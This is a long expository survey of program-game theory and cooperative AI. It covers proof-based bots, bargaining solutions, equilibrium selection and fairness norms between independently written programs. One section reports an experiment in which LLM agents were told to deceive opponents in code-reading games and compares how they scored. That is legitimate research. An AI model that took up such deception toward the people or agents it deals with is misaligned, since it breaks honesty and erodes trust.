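Suppose FairBot meets the ε-grounded bot. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the ε-grounded bot is certain to cooperate.

1. ⊢ □B → A, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the bot does.
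2. ⊢ A → B, because the bot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot.
3. Together these give ⊢ □B → B, and therefore ⊢ B by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded bot cooperates too. Oesterheld explains that playing against the ε-grounded bot is like playing against a copy of oneself. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, since line 2 already has the form of the statement it looks for. However, the ε-grounded bot has to run its opponent's whole proof search, so simulation now takes a lot of computation.

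PrudentBot is a bigger problem, because it cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded bot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the rule, so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If one programmer chooses ε = 0.1 and the other separately chooses θ = 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and the players expect 1.3 and 0.9 instead of 3 each. To cooperate with the ε-grounded bot for every ε up to 2/3, PrudentBot needs a θ of at most 1/3. It would then also cooperate with programs that cooperate with DefectBot two thirds of the time, and lose much of its advantage over FairBot.

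### DupocBot and CupodBot

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most *k* characters. CupodBot does the reverse, cooperating unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent defects. When *k* is large, two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect, even though CupodBot looks friendlier. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, and around 95% thought that the proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

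Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. The step method gives the answer when proofs can have any length. DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects at step 0, but they do the reverse at every later step, so DupocBot exploits CupodBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the bounded versions do the same, which would mean that both searches fail and each program takes its default action. But if one program found a short proof that the other's search fails, both would cooperate if that program was DupocBot and defect if it was CupodBot.

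Symmetry suggests, but does not prove, that these possibilities cannot occur. Exchanging C and D turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two should take opposite actions. But Critch and colleagues pointed out that the exchange leaves the proof checker unchanged, so a statement about C might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about D.

Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem with a proof system that treats the two actions alike:

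1. The system is Peano arithmetic with an extra constant for each action. An axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which.
2. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof gives a proof of the exchanged statement. Every symbol counts equally towards the length, so the two proofs are equally long.
3. Statements normally refer to programs by code numbers, which the exchange would leave unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression that contains the action constants, so that the exchange turns it into an expression for the program's mirror image.
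4. A program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the mirror-image search does. If both programs in a match are replaced by their mirror images, both actions are reversed.
5. Replacing DupocBot and CupodBot in this way gives the same match with the players' positions exchanged. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions.
6. DupocBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent cooperates, and the system proves nothing false. DupocBot must therefore be the one that defects.

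This holds for every *k*, whereas the results that use Löb's theorem need *k* to be large. With the usual payoffs, DupocBot's player gets 4 and CupodBot's player gets 0. Critch and colleagues asked about any proof system that meets certain efficiency conditions, so, strictly speaking, Duclaux and colleagues settle the question only for their own system.

Duclaux and colleagues also formalised their work in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines. Readers have to trust Lean, an existing library of mathematical logic, and ten definitions of things such as programs and proof length, but not the agents. The formalisation covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself. It proves 69 of the outcomes outright, including the one for DupocBot and CupodBot. For the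 other nine, it proves only what would happen if certain short proofs existed and what would happen if they did not.

These nine cases arise when a program has to prove, within its own length limit, that another search with the same limit fails. In one case, DupocBot meets a program that cooperates with every program except CupodBot, which it recognises by its text. This program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, finds none, and cooperates. DupocBot then has to prove that this search fails. If the proof is short enough, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects while the other program cooperates. Showing that the proof is short enough would settle an open problem about how briefly a proof system can prove that it contains no short contradictions.

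The same problem affects PrudentBot when its proofs have limited length. If all searches have the same limit, Duclaux and colleagues cannot determine whether PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot, CIMCIC or even itself. A much longer second search could replace PA+1, but PrudentBot's programmer would have to guess how far other people's programs search.

Another program defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues also show that this program defects against everybody when *k* is large, correcting Critch and colleagues, who thought it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. A proof that the program defects would also prove "if it cooperates, the opponent defects", because the first part would be false. The program would therefore defect, and Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists.

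### The same target in larger games

Oesterheld's argument for FairBot and the ε-grounded bot extends to any two-player game and any target profile of definite actions, because it does not depend on the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Player 1's program plays its part in the target if it can prove that player 2's program does. Player 2's program plays its part immediately with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates player 1's program and plays its part if that program does. The same three-line argument shows that both programs play the target. The two programs can specify different punishments, because neither ends up punishing the other.

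A pair of programs that reaches the target is an equilibrium only if each program also deters the other player from deviating. An ε that works in one game may be too large for another. For example, a bot that copies its opponent can use an ε of up to 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma, but only up to 1/2 in Chicken.

Different values of ε can cause more harm if the target changes from round to round. Recall the game in which two players each fight or relinquish, where a lone fighter gets 10 and two fighters get 2 each. Suppose the players submit correlated ε-grounded bots with the same schedule and the same punishment. Player 1 fights in odd rounds and player 2 in even ones, and if anyone fights out of turn, both fight in every later round. The programs read the same random numbers, but player 1's program has ε = 0.01 and player 2's has ε = 0.1.

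Each program counts the numbers before the first one below its own ε, so the two may be in different rounds. Suppose the sequence begins 0.50, 0.62, 0.05, 0.004. The programs run on shortened copies of it, beginning with the shortest:

| Sequence starts at | Player 1's program | Player 2's program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | round 1, fights | round 1, relinquishes |
| 0.05 | round 2, relinquishes | round 1, relinquishes |
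| 0.62 | round 3, fights | round 2, fights |
| 0.50 (the real game) | round 4, fights | round 3, fights |

When the sequence starts at 0.62, it is round 3 for player 1's program, when player 2 should have relinquished, but round 2 for player 2's program, when player 1 should have. Each program treats the other as a deviator, so both fight in the real game. Over all possible sequences, both players fight 73% of the time, and their expected payoffs are about 3.17 and 2.35. If both had used 0.01, or both had used 0.1, each player's expected payoff would have been roughly 5. A target that stays the same in every round avoids this problem.

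With more players, programs may also test for who deviated in incompatible ways. In the three-player game with two potential defectors, suppose players 1 and 3 submit programs that search for proofs, and player 2 submits an ε-grounded bot that simulates player 3 and copies the result. By Löb's theorem, all three play their parts, and each gets 6.

Now player 3 switches to DefectBot, and player 2's bot defects in response. Player 1's program clears a player of suspicion if it can prove that the player would play its part given a proof in PA that everyone does. This test clears a punisher whose program acts on proofs, but player 2's bot acts on the simulation's result. To clear player 2, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. Player 1's program therefore has two suspects. If it punishes the first in numerical order, it takes 3 units from player 2 and gives them to player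 3, who ends with about 11. Checking player 3 first would have worked here, but it would fail if player 3's program were the one that simulates.

Punishments can also undermine each other. In the pirate game, two lawyers limit pirate 1's payoff to 9 if he defects. If pirate 2's program hires a lawyer but pirate 3's program defects, pirate 1 gets 14, although all three programs had the same target.

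### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied programs that language models wrote for two repeated games. To test whether models could understand such programs, they first had each model read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a strategy that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on strategies that randomise.

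In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 rewrote their programs over ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw the code the other had submitted at the previous stage, then wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game. The programs could also read each other's current code. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one, so cooperating means leaving the opponent's coins alone.

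The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, cooperative agents to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents to deceive where it would help. They ran each pairing ten times. The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. All three types did best against the cooperative agents, which lost to the other two by moderate margins.

The programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, but in the Coin Game they generally became more complex. One program simulated a greedy opponent's reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best resulting score.

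Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs in an evolutionary model, where agent types with above-average payoffs become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both.

The cooperation in these experiments is only weak evidence for program equilibrium, because tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without reading any code. The same model also wrote both programs in each match, which probably made them more compatible than programs by unrelated authors. And both games have an obvious way to cooperate, so the agents never had to choose between several good outcomes.

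### Parameters instead of programs

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with numbers that players can adjust gradually, as in the training of a neural network. In their simplest model, two players choose numbers θ₁ and θ₂, and player 1 cooperates with probability

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂),

where σ is a smooth increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and σ(0) = 1/2. Player 2's rule is the same with the numbers exchanged. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number.

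Each player repeatedly changes their own number in the direction that raises their own payoff. Write *R* for the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator, and *S* for cooperating with a defector. If both players start near 0, they at first move towards cooperation when γ is greater than

γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*),

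provided that the denominator is positive.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, γ* is 1/3. Similarly, the ε-grounded bot must copy its opponent with probability at least 1/3 to deter defection. In Chicken, γ* is 0, so any positive coupling is enough. In the game where players fight or relinquish, γ* is 1.5 if relinquishing counts as cooperation, but a stronger coupling would at first lead players towards both relinquishing, which gives them nothing.

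Todorov and colleagues prove this threshold only for the first steps of learning in symmetric games with two players and two actions. The players in their model do not choose γ. In other experiments, neural networks also learned how strongly to respond to the opponent. They reached high payoffs when they began with enough coupling, but did not reliably learn coupling when they began with none.

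## Many efficient outcomes and no agreement on which

Programs by different authors can work well together if the authors aim for the same outcome, but most games offer many. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, distinguish two cases. In a pure coordination problem, the players don't care which efficient equilibrium they reach, as when two people choose which side of a corridor to walk on. In a bargaining problem, the players still share an interest in reaching an efficient equilibrium, but they rank the options differently.

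The folk theorem does not single out one efficient outcome, because it sustains nearly all of them, along with many inefficient ones. Game theorists call the task of choosing one the equilibrium selection problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that an economist who only wants to predict behaviour may be satisfied with a full list of equilibria. People who build agents, however, have to get all the agents to play the same equilibrium. Otherwise each agent may play its part in an equilibrium that slightly favours its own side, and the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

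### The Scheduling Game

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate the problem with two people who let programs arrange a meeting for them. There are three possible time slots, and the meeting takes place only if both programs choose the same one:

| Choices of the two programs | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
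|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Meeting at Slot 1 or Slot 2 is efficient, but meeting at Slot 3 is not, since Slot 1 is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Each player's minimax value is 3/7, because an opponent can hold the player to that payoff by choosing the player's favourite slot with probability 1/7 and each of the others with probability 3/7. If the players can correlate their choices, the folk theorem therefore covers every efficient split of 4 units, from (3, 1) to (1, 3), and many worse outcomes, down to 3/7 each.

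Now consider two programs that each player might submit. The stubborn program always chooses its owner's favourite slot. The yielding program does the same unless the opponent's code is exactly the stubborn program, in which case it chooses the opponent's favourite. Player 2's yielding program, for example, chooses Slot 1 if it reads "always Slot 1" and Slot 2 if it reads anything else. The payoffs are:

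| | Player 2 is stubborn | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is stubborn** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A stubborn program and a yielding one form a program equilibrium with an efficient outcome. Each of the four programs belongs to such an equilibrium, but two stubborn programs fail to coordinate when paired with each other.

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will submit the yielding program with probability *p* and the stubborn one otherwise. This belief is plausible because, as DiGiovanni and colleagues explain, the yielding program gets its owner's favourite slot from opponents that give way and avoids a clash with an opponent that never does. Against this mixture, "always Slot 1" earns 3*p* on average. If player 1 submits any other program, player 2's program chooses Slot 2, so player 1 earns at most 1. "Always Slot 1" is therefore player 1's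 best reply if *p* is above 1/3. If player 2 has the corresponding belief about player 1, player 2 submits "always Slot 2", and both players get nothing.

Thinking one step further does not help. A player who expects a stubborn opponent should submit a program that yields, but if both players do this, neither program finds the text it is looking for. Each then chooses its owner's favourite slot, and they miss each other again.

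### Equilibrium with mistaken beliefs

The two stubborn programs are not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would do better by switching to Slot 2 or Slot 1 respectively. With the beliefs described above, however, they form what game theorists call a subjective equilibrium. Each player *i* has a belief βᵢ, which is a probability distribution over the programs that the other player might submit. Programs and beliefs together are a subjective equilibrium if each player's program maximises

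E[ *U*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) ], with *p*ⱼ drawn from βᵢ,

where *U*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff in the program game. The beliefs need not be correct.

Nash equilibrium is a poor tool for studying failures of equilibrium selection because it assumes that the players already expect the same equilibrium, which subjective equilibrium does not assume.

One might object that almost any behaviour is optimal under some belief. In the Scheduling Game, though, the beliefs don't have to be strange. The stubborn program is a best reply to the yielding program, which is itself a best reply to the stubborn program. Both players could therefore know that the other is rational, know that the other knows this, and so on, and still miss each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues also turn the permissiveness of the concept to their advantage. They look for programs that players would prefer under a wide range of beliefs, and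 a result of this kind is stronger than one that assumes the beliefs are accurate. (Their solution is renegotiation, in which programs try to improve on an outcome that would otherwise be inefficient.)

### Why reading the code does not settle it

Transparent programs can still fail to coordinate, even though each has complete information about the other when it acts. The players choose their programs before either program reads anything, so a program can respond to its opponent's code only in the way its owner chose without having seen that code. Transparency therefore moves the selection problem from the choice of actions to the choice of programs.

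A similar disagreement arose over *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a forum post about AI systems built by separate developers. One commenter argued that selection problems require agents that don't know who their partner is, and that the outcome should be fairly good if even one agent knows. This is plausible if that agent can respond to what it learns. But a stubborn program ignores its opponent's source code, despite having all of it, because its owner expected to gain by submitting a program that does so. To prevent the clash, the owners would need the information before they submit their programs.

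Making the programs adaptable doesn't remove the difficulty. If each program chooses the slot the other player prefers, player 1's program chooses Slot 2 and player 2's chooses Slot 1, so they fail to coordinate. Exactly one program has to adapt, and the player whose program doesn't adapt gets 2 units more than the other. The rule "player 2 adapts" works if both programs contain it, but player 2 would prefer the opposite rule. The order in which programs search for proofs can also determine which one adapts, so the players can disagree about that order too.

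### Symmetry and focal points

When the players' positions are identical, symmetry is a reason to treat them equally. In the Scheduling Game, they could let a fair coin choose between Slots 1 and 2, which gives each an expected payoff of 2. Stastny and colleagues note that every impartial standard selects this solution in a symmetric game. A standard is impartial if swapping the players doesn't change its result.

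However, the players need a shared coin. If they follow the same rule but randomise independently, neither can expect more than 1, which they could get for certain by choosing Slot 3. They must also be willing to accept the coin toss. The Scheduling Game is symmetric, yet a player who expects the other to yield does better by refusing to yield. Stastny and colleagues assume that people who know the risk of failure will not insist on an outcome that no impartial standard supports. They consider this a minimal assumption, but the beliefs in the example violate it.

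In asymmetric games, impartial standards can conflict. Suppose two players can meet at one place for payoffs of 4 and 1, or at another for 2 and 2. The first place gives the larger total, and the second is more equal. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises their product. Impartiality still rules out some demands. If the alternatives were (15, 10) and (1, 11), player 2 could not defend (1, 11) on any impartial standard, since it has a smaller total, is less equal, and leaves the worse-off player with less.

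Players can also rely on a focal point, an outcome that stands out to everyone for reasons that may have nothing to do with payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go if they had agreed to meet somebody in New York but had forgotten to say where, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, object that focal points are seldom the best outcomes available, because nobody chose them with the present situation in mind. In their example, two colleagues want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a poor one at the railway station. A meal together is worth 3 to each at a good restaurant and 1 at the station. If the station is the natural place to meet, they will find each other there but eat badly. Slot 3 could be such a focal point in the Scheduling Game, since it is the only slot that treats the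 players alike, but it would give them 2 units in total instead of 4.

### Talking first

Farrell and Rabin find it odd to study coordination between people who cannot speak to each other, when most people can. They examine cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. A player can always ignore such messages, but Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for whether a message is credible. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the announced plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm choosing Slot 1" passes both tests in the Scheduling Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I'm going to cooperate" fails both, because the speaker does better by defecting even if believed, and wants to be believed even when planning to defect.

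If only one player speaks, that player can announce a favourite slot and get it. If both speak at once, player 1 may announce Slot 1 while player 2 announces Slot 2. Each message would be credible alone, but together they conflict and don't settle which slot to use. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. The players could simulate a coin toss, for instance by each saying "odd" or "even", with one player winning if the words match and the other if they don't. Farrell and Rabin doubt that they would, and expect each to argue for their preferred equilibrium. They also cite a 1989 experiment with a similar game in which two-way talk coordinated the players much less well than one-way talk, although many of the announcements in that experiment were not credible in the first place.

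Longer conversations limit the players' losses. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, proved that if two players talk for long enough and then play an equilibrium, each gets at least as much as in that player's worst efficient Nash equilibrium. Intuitively, a player can always give up and let the other choose. In the Scheduling Game, this guarantees each player 1, so they may still lose up to half of the 4 available units. The result also assumes that the players have correct expectations of each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that in Rabin's alternative model, which drops this assumption, the guarantee no longer holds.

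*Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* combines the two approaches by letting players negotiate only over a focal set of equilibria, which can make the outcome more efficient. The players must then share a view of which equilibria are focal.

In a program game, the players can also talk about the programs themselves. The forum post on separately built systems suggests three levels of agreement. The developers could build a single agent together, agree on the designs of all their agents, or agree only on a procedure for the highest-stakes encounters. The third requires the least cooperation, but the developers must still settle on a procedure before their agents meet.

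### Evolution and learning

The players could find an equilibrium by trial and error instead of choosing one. Learning algorithms often reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard algorithms learn mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, both when the game is repeated and when the players submit programs.

Better algorithms still leave a problem if the agents learn separately. In the forum post's example, two teams each train a population of agents until it settles on fair behaviour that no mutant can displace. Agents do well within their own population, but the two populations will probably have settled on different equilibria, so an agent from one may do disastrously against an agent from the other.

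Stastny and colleagues tested this with two learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation. One accounts for how its behaviour affects what the opponent learns. The other resembles tit for tat, but aims at whatever measure of collective welfare the programmer specifies. They trained agents in pairs and then matched agents from different pairs. In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, the new pairs usually cooperated as well. They did less well in two asymmetric games, including a repeated version of the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). Performance fell slightly when both agents had learned to pursue the same measure of welfare, and sharply when they had learned different ones.

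Agents could mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating. In an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, agents based on tit for tat sometimes classified an opponent's actions as defection and punished it for them, even though the opponent was also pursuing an impartial standard.

### Capable agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for disagreement over which principle to use when choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. It may arise even among very capable agents, because skill at maximising one's own payoff does not determine which principle to follow. Following any of them can be a best reply to an opponent who follows the same one. For example, the forum post describes a repeated game of Chicken with unequal payoffs that has at least three defensible solutions. The players could take turns, for average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. They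 could equalise their payoffs by playing one outcome twelve times for every seven times they play the other. Or player 2 could demand more, on the grounds that player 2 can hurt player 1 more than the reverse. Conitzer and Oesterheld don't discuss disagreement about norms, but they regard equilibrium selection as important and neglected even for the highly advanced agents their research agenda concerns.

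The best reply is that capable agents would recognise the disagreement and have a strong reason to resolve it, since all of them lose if they fail to coordinate. Stastny and colleagues built a simple agent that does this. It has a list of acceptable welfare measures, and if its opponent seems to be following a different measure, it picks again from the list instead of punishing. In the repeated game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no measure in common. More sophisticated agents might discuss the principles themselves and agree on which to adopt.

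This reply shows that capable agents can avoid many failures, but they can still disagree about who should give way. As Stastny and colleagues found, a flexible agent ends up following the measure of an opponent that accepts only one. The same thing happens in the Scheduling Game. Suppose a flexible program accepts either efficient slot, and two flexible programs toss a shared coin:

| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 is stubborn |
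|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 is stubborn** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, and it has an equilibrium in which each player is stubborn half the time. They then fail to meet in a quarter of all games, and each gets 1.5 on average instead of the 2 they would get if both were flexible.

A player can discourage stubbornness by submitting a program that tosses the coin with flexible programs and refuses to meet stubborn ones. If both players submit this program, each gets 2 and neither gains by switching. But against a stubborn program it gets nothing, whereas a fully flexible program would get 1. Its author also has to decide which programs count as stubborn, and the other player may disagree. For example, they may disagree about whether a program that accepts only a coin favouring its owner 60 to 40 is refusing to compromise or making a fair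 offer.

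## Bargaining solutions as common targets

Programmers would not need to argue about which offers are fair if their programs could compute a fair outcome from the base game's payoffs. Economists have proposed several rules for this, called bargaining solutions. Each takes the set of feasible payoffs and the disagreement point, which is what the players get if they fail to agree, and picks one outcome. Two programmers who have never been in contact will arrive at the same target profile if they know the same game and use the same rule. Their programs can then play it conditionally, for example by searching for a proof that the other program plays its part.

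### Four ways to divide the gains

Suppose two players can make one of two deals. Deal A is worth 6 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. Deal B is worth nothing to player 1 and 5 to player 2. Without a deal, both get 0, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The players can use a shared random signal to draw lots between the deals, and either can throw away part of their own payoff. The feasible payoffs are then all the pairs with

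*u*₁ + 2*u*₂ ≤ 10 and *u*₁ ≤ 6,

where neither payoff is negative. Every efficient outcome is a lottery between the two deals, and the players disagree about how likely deal A should be. Four well-known solutions give four answers:

| Solution | Rule | Probability of deal A | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | maximise the product of the players' gains | 5/6 | 5, 2.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | give each player the same fraction of their best possible gain | 5/8 | 3.75, 3.125 |
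| Egalitarian | give both players the same gain, as large as possible | 5/9 | 3.33, 3.33 |
| Utilitarian | maximise the sum of the payoffs | 1 | 6, 2 |

For the Nash solution, *u*₁ is 10 − 2*u*₂ on the efficient line, so the product is (10 − 2*u*₂)*u*₂, which is largest at *u*₂ = 2.5. John Nash showed in 1950 that his solution is the only one with these four properties:

- The outcome is efficient.
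- Players in identical positions get the same payoff (symmetry).
- The outcome does not depend on the units or the zero point of anyone's utility (scale invariance).
- If some of the outcomes that the rule did not pick become unavailable, it still picks the same one (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Ehud Kalai, who later co-wrote the commitment folk theorem, and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the last property in 1975. In the example, player 1 can get at most 6. Without this limit, player 1 could get up to 10, and both solutions would give (5, 2.5). The limit does not change the Nash solution because it excludes only outcomes that the Nash solution does not pick. It reduces player 1's payoff under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from 5 to 3.75 because it reduces player 1's best possible gain from 10 to 6.

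Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other three axioms and added monotonicity, the requirement that a player with better options should not end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the limits are at first *u*₂ ≤ 3 and 3*u*₁ + 2*u*₂ ≤ 18, for which the Nash solution is (4, 3). New options then extend the feasible set to the one in the example. Whatever player 1 gets, player 2 can now get at least as much as before, and player 1's best possible payoff is still 6. Yet the Nash solution moves to (5, 2.5), so player 2 loses half a unit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (4.5, 2.25) to (3.75, 3.125), so player 2 gains.

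The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions require comparing one player's utility with another's. Utilities describe a player's preferences, including preferences between lotteries, and multiplying them all by 3 leaves those preferences unchanged. Yet tripling player 2's payoffs moves the egalitarian solution to deal A and the utilitarian solution from deal A to deal B. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still pick the same lotteries. The programs could first rescale the payoffs so that each player's best possible gain is 1. The egalitarian solution would then coincide with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the utilitarian solution would pick deal A, as it does with the original payoffs. But the programmers would have to agree on this rescaling too.

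All four solutions take the disagreement point as given, although players may be able to profit by changing it. Later proposals such as the coco value and the ROSE value differ mainly in how they deal with threats.

### When programs use different rules

Suppose player 1's program accepts only the Nash solution and player 2's only the egalitarian one. Player 1 demands 5 and player 2 demands 3.33, but 5 + 2 × 3.33 is 11.67, which is more than 10. No outcome meets both demands, so both players get 0. Player 1 would have got 3.33 by accepting the egalitarian solution, or player 2 would have got 2.5 by accepting the Nash solution.

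Two programs that use the same rule form a program equilibrium for any choice of rule, so the players can't choose a rule by looking for an equilibrium. In the example, player 1 does best under the utilitarian solution, followed by Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian, and player 2's ranking is the reverse. Each player can therefore find respectable axioms to support a rule that gives them a higher payoff. Experiments with human bargainers don't settle the choice either, since they have found no consistent support for any of the usual solutions.

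Programmers who choose the same rule can still write programs that make incompatible demands if they describe the game differently. Suppose both use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but player 1's programmer overlooks the limit of 6 on player 1's payoff. Player 1's program then demands 5 and player 2's demands 3.125, which are incompatible. The mistake would have done no harm if both had used the Nash solution.

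Still, a common rule makes coordination much easier. Programmers can agree in advance on one of a few rules instead of negotiating a separate target for each game, and they can then apply that rule to games nobody has thought of yet.

### Accepting an unfair deal some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) describes a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which players each get 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. An opponent might offer to cooperate in only three rounds if you cooperate in all four, which would give you 9 and the opponent 14. Accepting would get you more than mutual defection, but if others can predict that you will accept, they have no reason to offer anything better. Yudkowsky would refuse this deal but accept one that gives him 10 and the opponent 11. Since the opponent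 also gets less than 12, nobody can gain by inventing a self-serving idea of fairness.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, describes a version that uses probabilities. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who considers $5 fair accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

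(5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

The responder accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so a proposer who keeps $6 expects slightly less than the $5 from a fair split. The exponent makes the proposer's expected payoff fall slightly as the offer gets worse for the responder.

In the example with two deals, suppose player 2 considers the egalitarian solution fair and player 1 demands the Nash solution. Player 2 accepts (5, 2.5) with probability just under 2/3, so that player 1 expects slightly less than the 3.33 it would get from the egalitarian solution. With Yudkowsky's exponent, the probability is 0.664, and the expected payoffs are 3.32 and 1.66. Compared with always accepting, player 1 loses about 1.68 and player 2 about 0.84. Compared with the egalitarian solution, player 1 loses only about 0.01 and player 2 loses 1.67. Both still do much better than if player 2 refused outright.

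*Probabilistic Negotiation*, a later post about the same rule, drew the objection in discussion that flatly refusing anything less than the fair split would deter greed just as well, since a rational proposer who knows the responder's policy would offer the fair split anyway. That is true of opportunists, but the probabilistic rule is better when player 1 sincerely believes in the Nash solution and won't move, since player 2 then gets 1.66 instead of 0. The drawback is that player 1 has almost no reason to reconsider.

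Because the penalty is so small, the rule is also sensitive to how other players behave. Suppose some player 2s always accept (5, 2.5), and player 1 has to choose a demand without knowing which kind it faces. If more than about 1 in 125 always accept, demanding 5 gives player 1 more on average than offering the egalitarian split. If a tenth do, the others have to lower their acceptance probability to 63% to remove the gain. If two thirds do, the others can't remove it. Yudkowsky uses this problem to explain why people reject low offers more often than his formula does. In the experiments he cites, responders accepted 79% of $4 offers but only 45% of $3 offers, whereas the formula gives 71% for $3. A program that can read its opponent's code can instead demand 5 from players who always accept and offer the egalitarian split to the rest.

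The rule also fails if player 1 gets a second chance. Player 1 could demand 5 and, if player 2 refuses, settle for 3.33, for an expected payoff of 4.44 instead of the fair 3.33. To prevent this, player 2's program would have to end the bargaining after a refusal or accept less often from the start. Yudkowsky warns in his 2013 post that the calculation has to include the other side's alternatives, such as a shop next door that makes the same offer.

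Finally, the draw has to be genuine. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author told an employer that an average performance rating would mean a 90% chance of staying in the job, received that rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The employer did not see the roll. In a program game, the opponent can read the code that makes the draw but must not be able to predict the random bits, as with ε-grounded bots.

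### Meeting below the efficient line

The ultimatum game has a proposer and a responder, but two programs in symmetric positions have no such roles. Suppose player 2, rather than player 1, makes the proposal and chooses the egalitarian solution. Player 1 considers the Nash solution fair and accepts with probability just under 3/4, so that player 2's expected payoff is just under 2.5. Player 1's expected payoff is then also just under 2.5, compared with 3.32 when player 1 proposes.

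In the discussion below Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a solution that treats the players alike. Each player gets what the *other* considers fair for them. Player 1 gets 3.33, as in player 2's egalitarian solution, and player 2 gets 2.5, as in player 1's Nash solution. The players can achieve this with a shared lottery that picks the Nash solution with probability 1/3, the egalitarian solution with probability 1/2, and no deal with probability 1/6:

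| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the Nash solution | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both accept the egalitarian solution | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Neither gives in | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 proposes, player 2 sometimes accepts | 3.32 | 1.66 |
| Player 2 proposes, player 1 sometimes accepts | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Each gets what the other considers fair | 3.33 | 2.5 |

Programs that search for proofs can find this compromise if they agree on the order in which to consider possible outcomes. Each program accepts an outcome only if it gives the opponent no more than the program's own fairness standard allows. The programs consider the most valuable outcomes first, use a stronger proof system for each successive one, and skip any that they do not accept. Player 2's program skips (5, 2.5), player 1's skips (3.33, 3.33), and both accept (3.33, 2.5).

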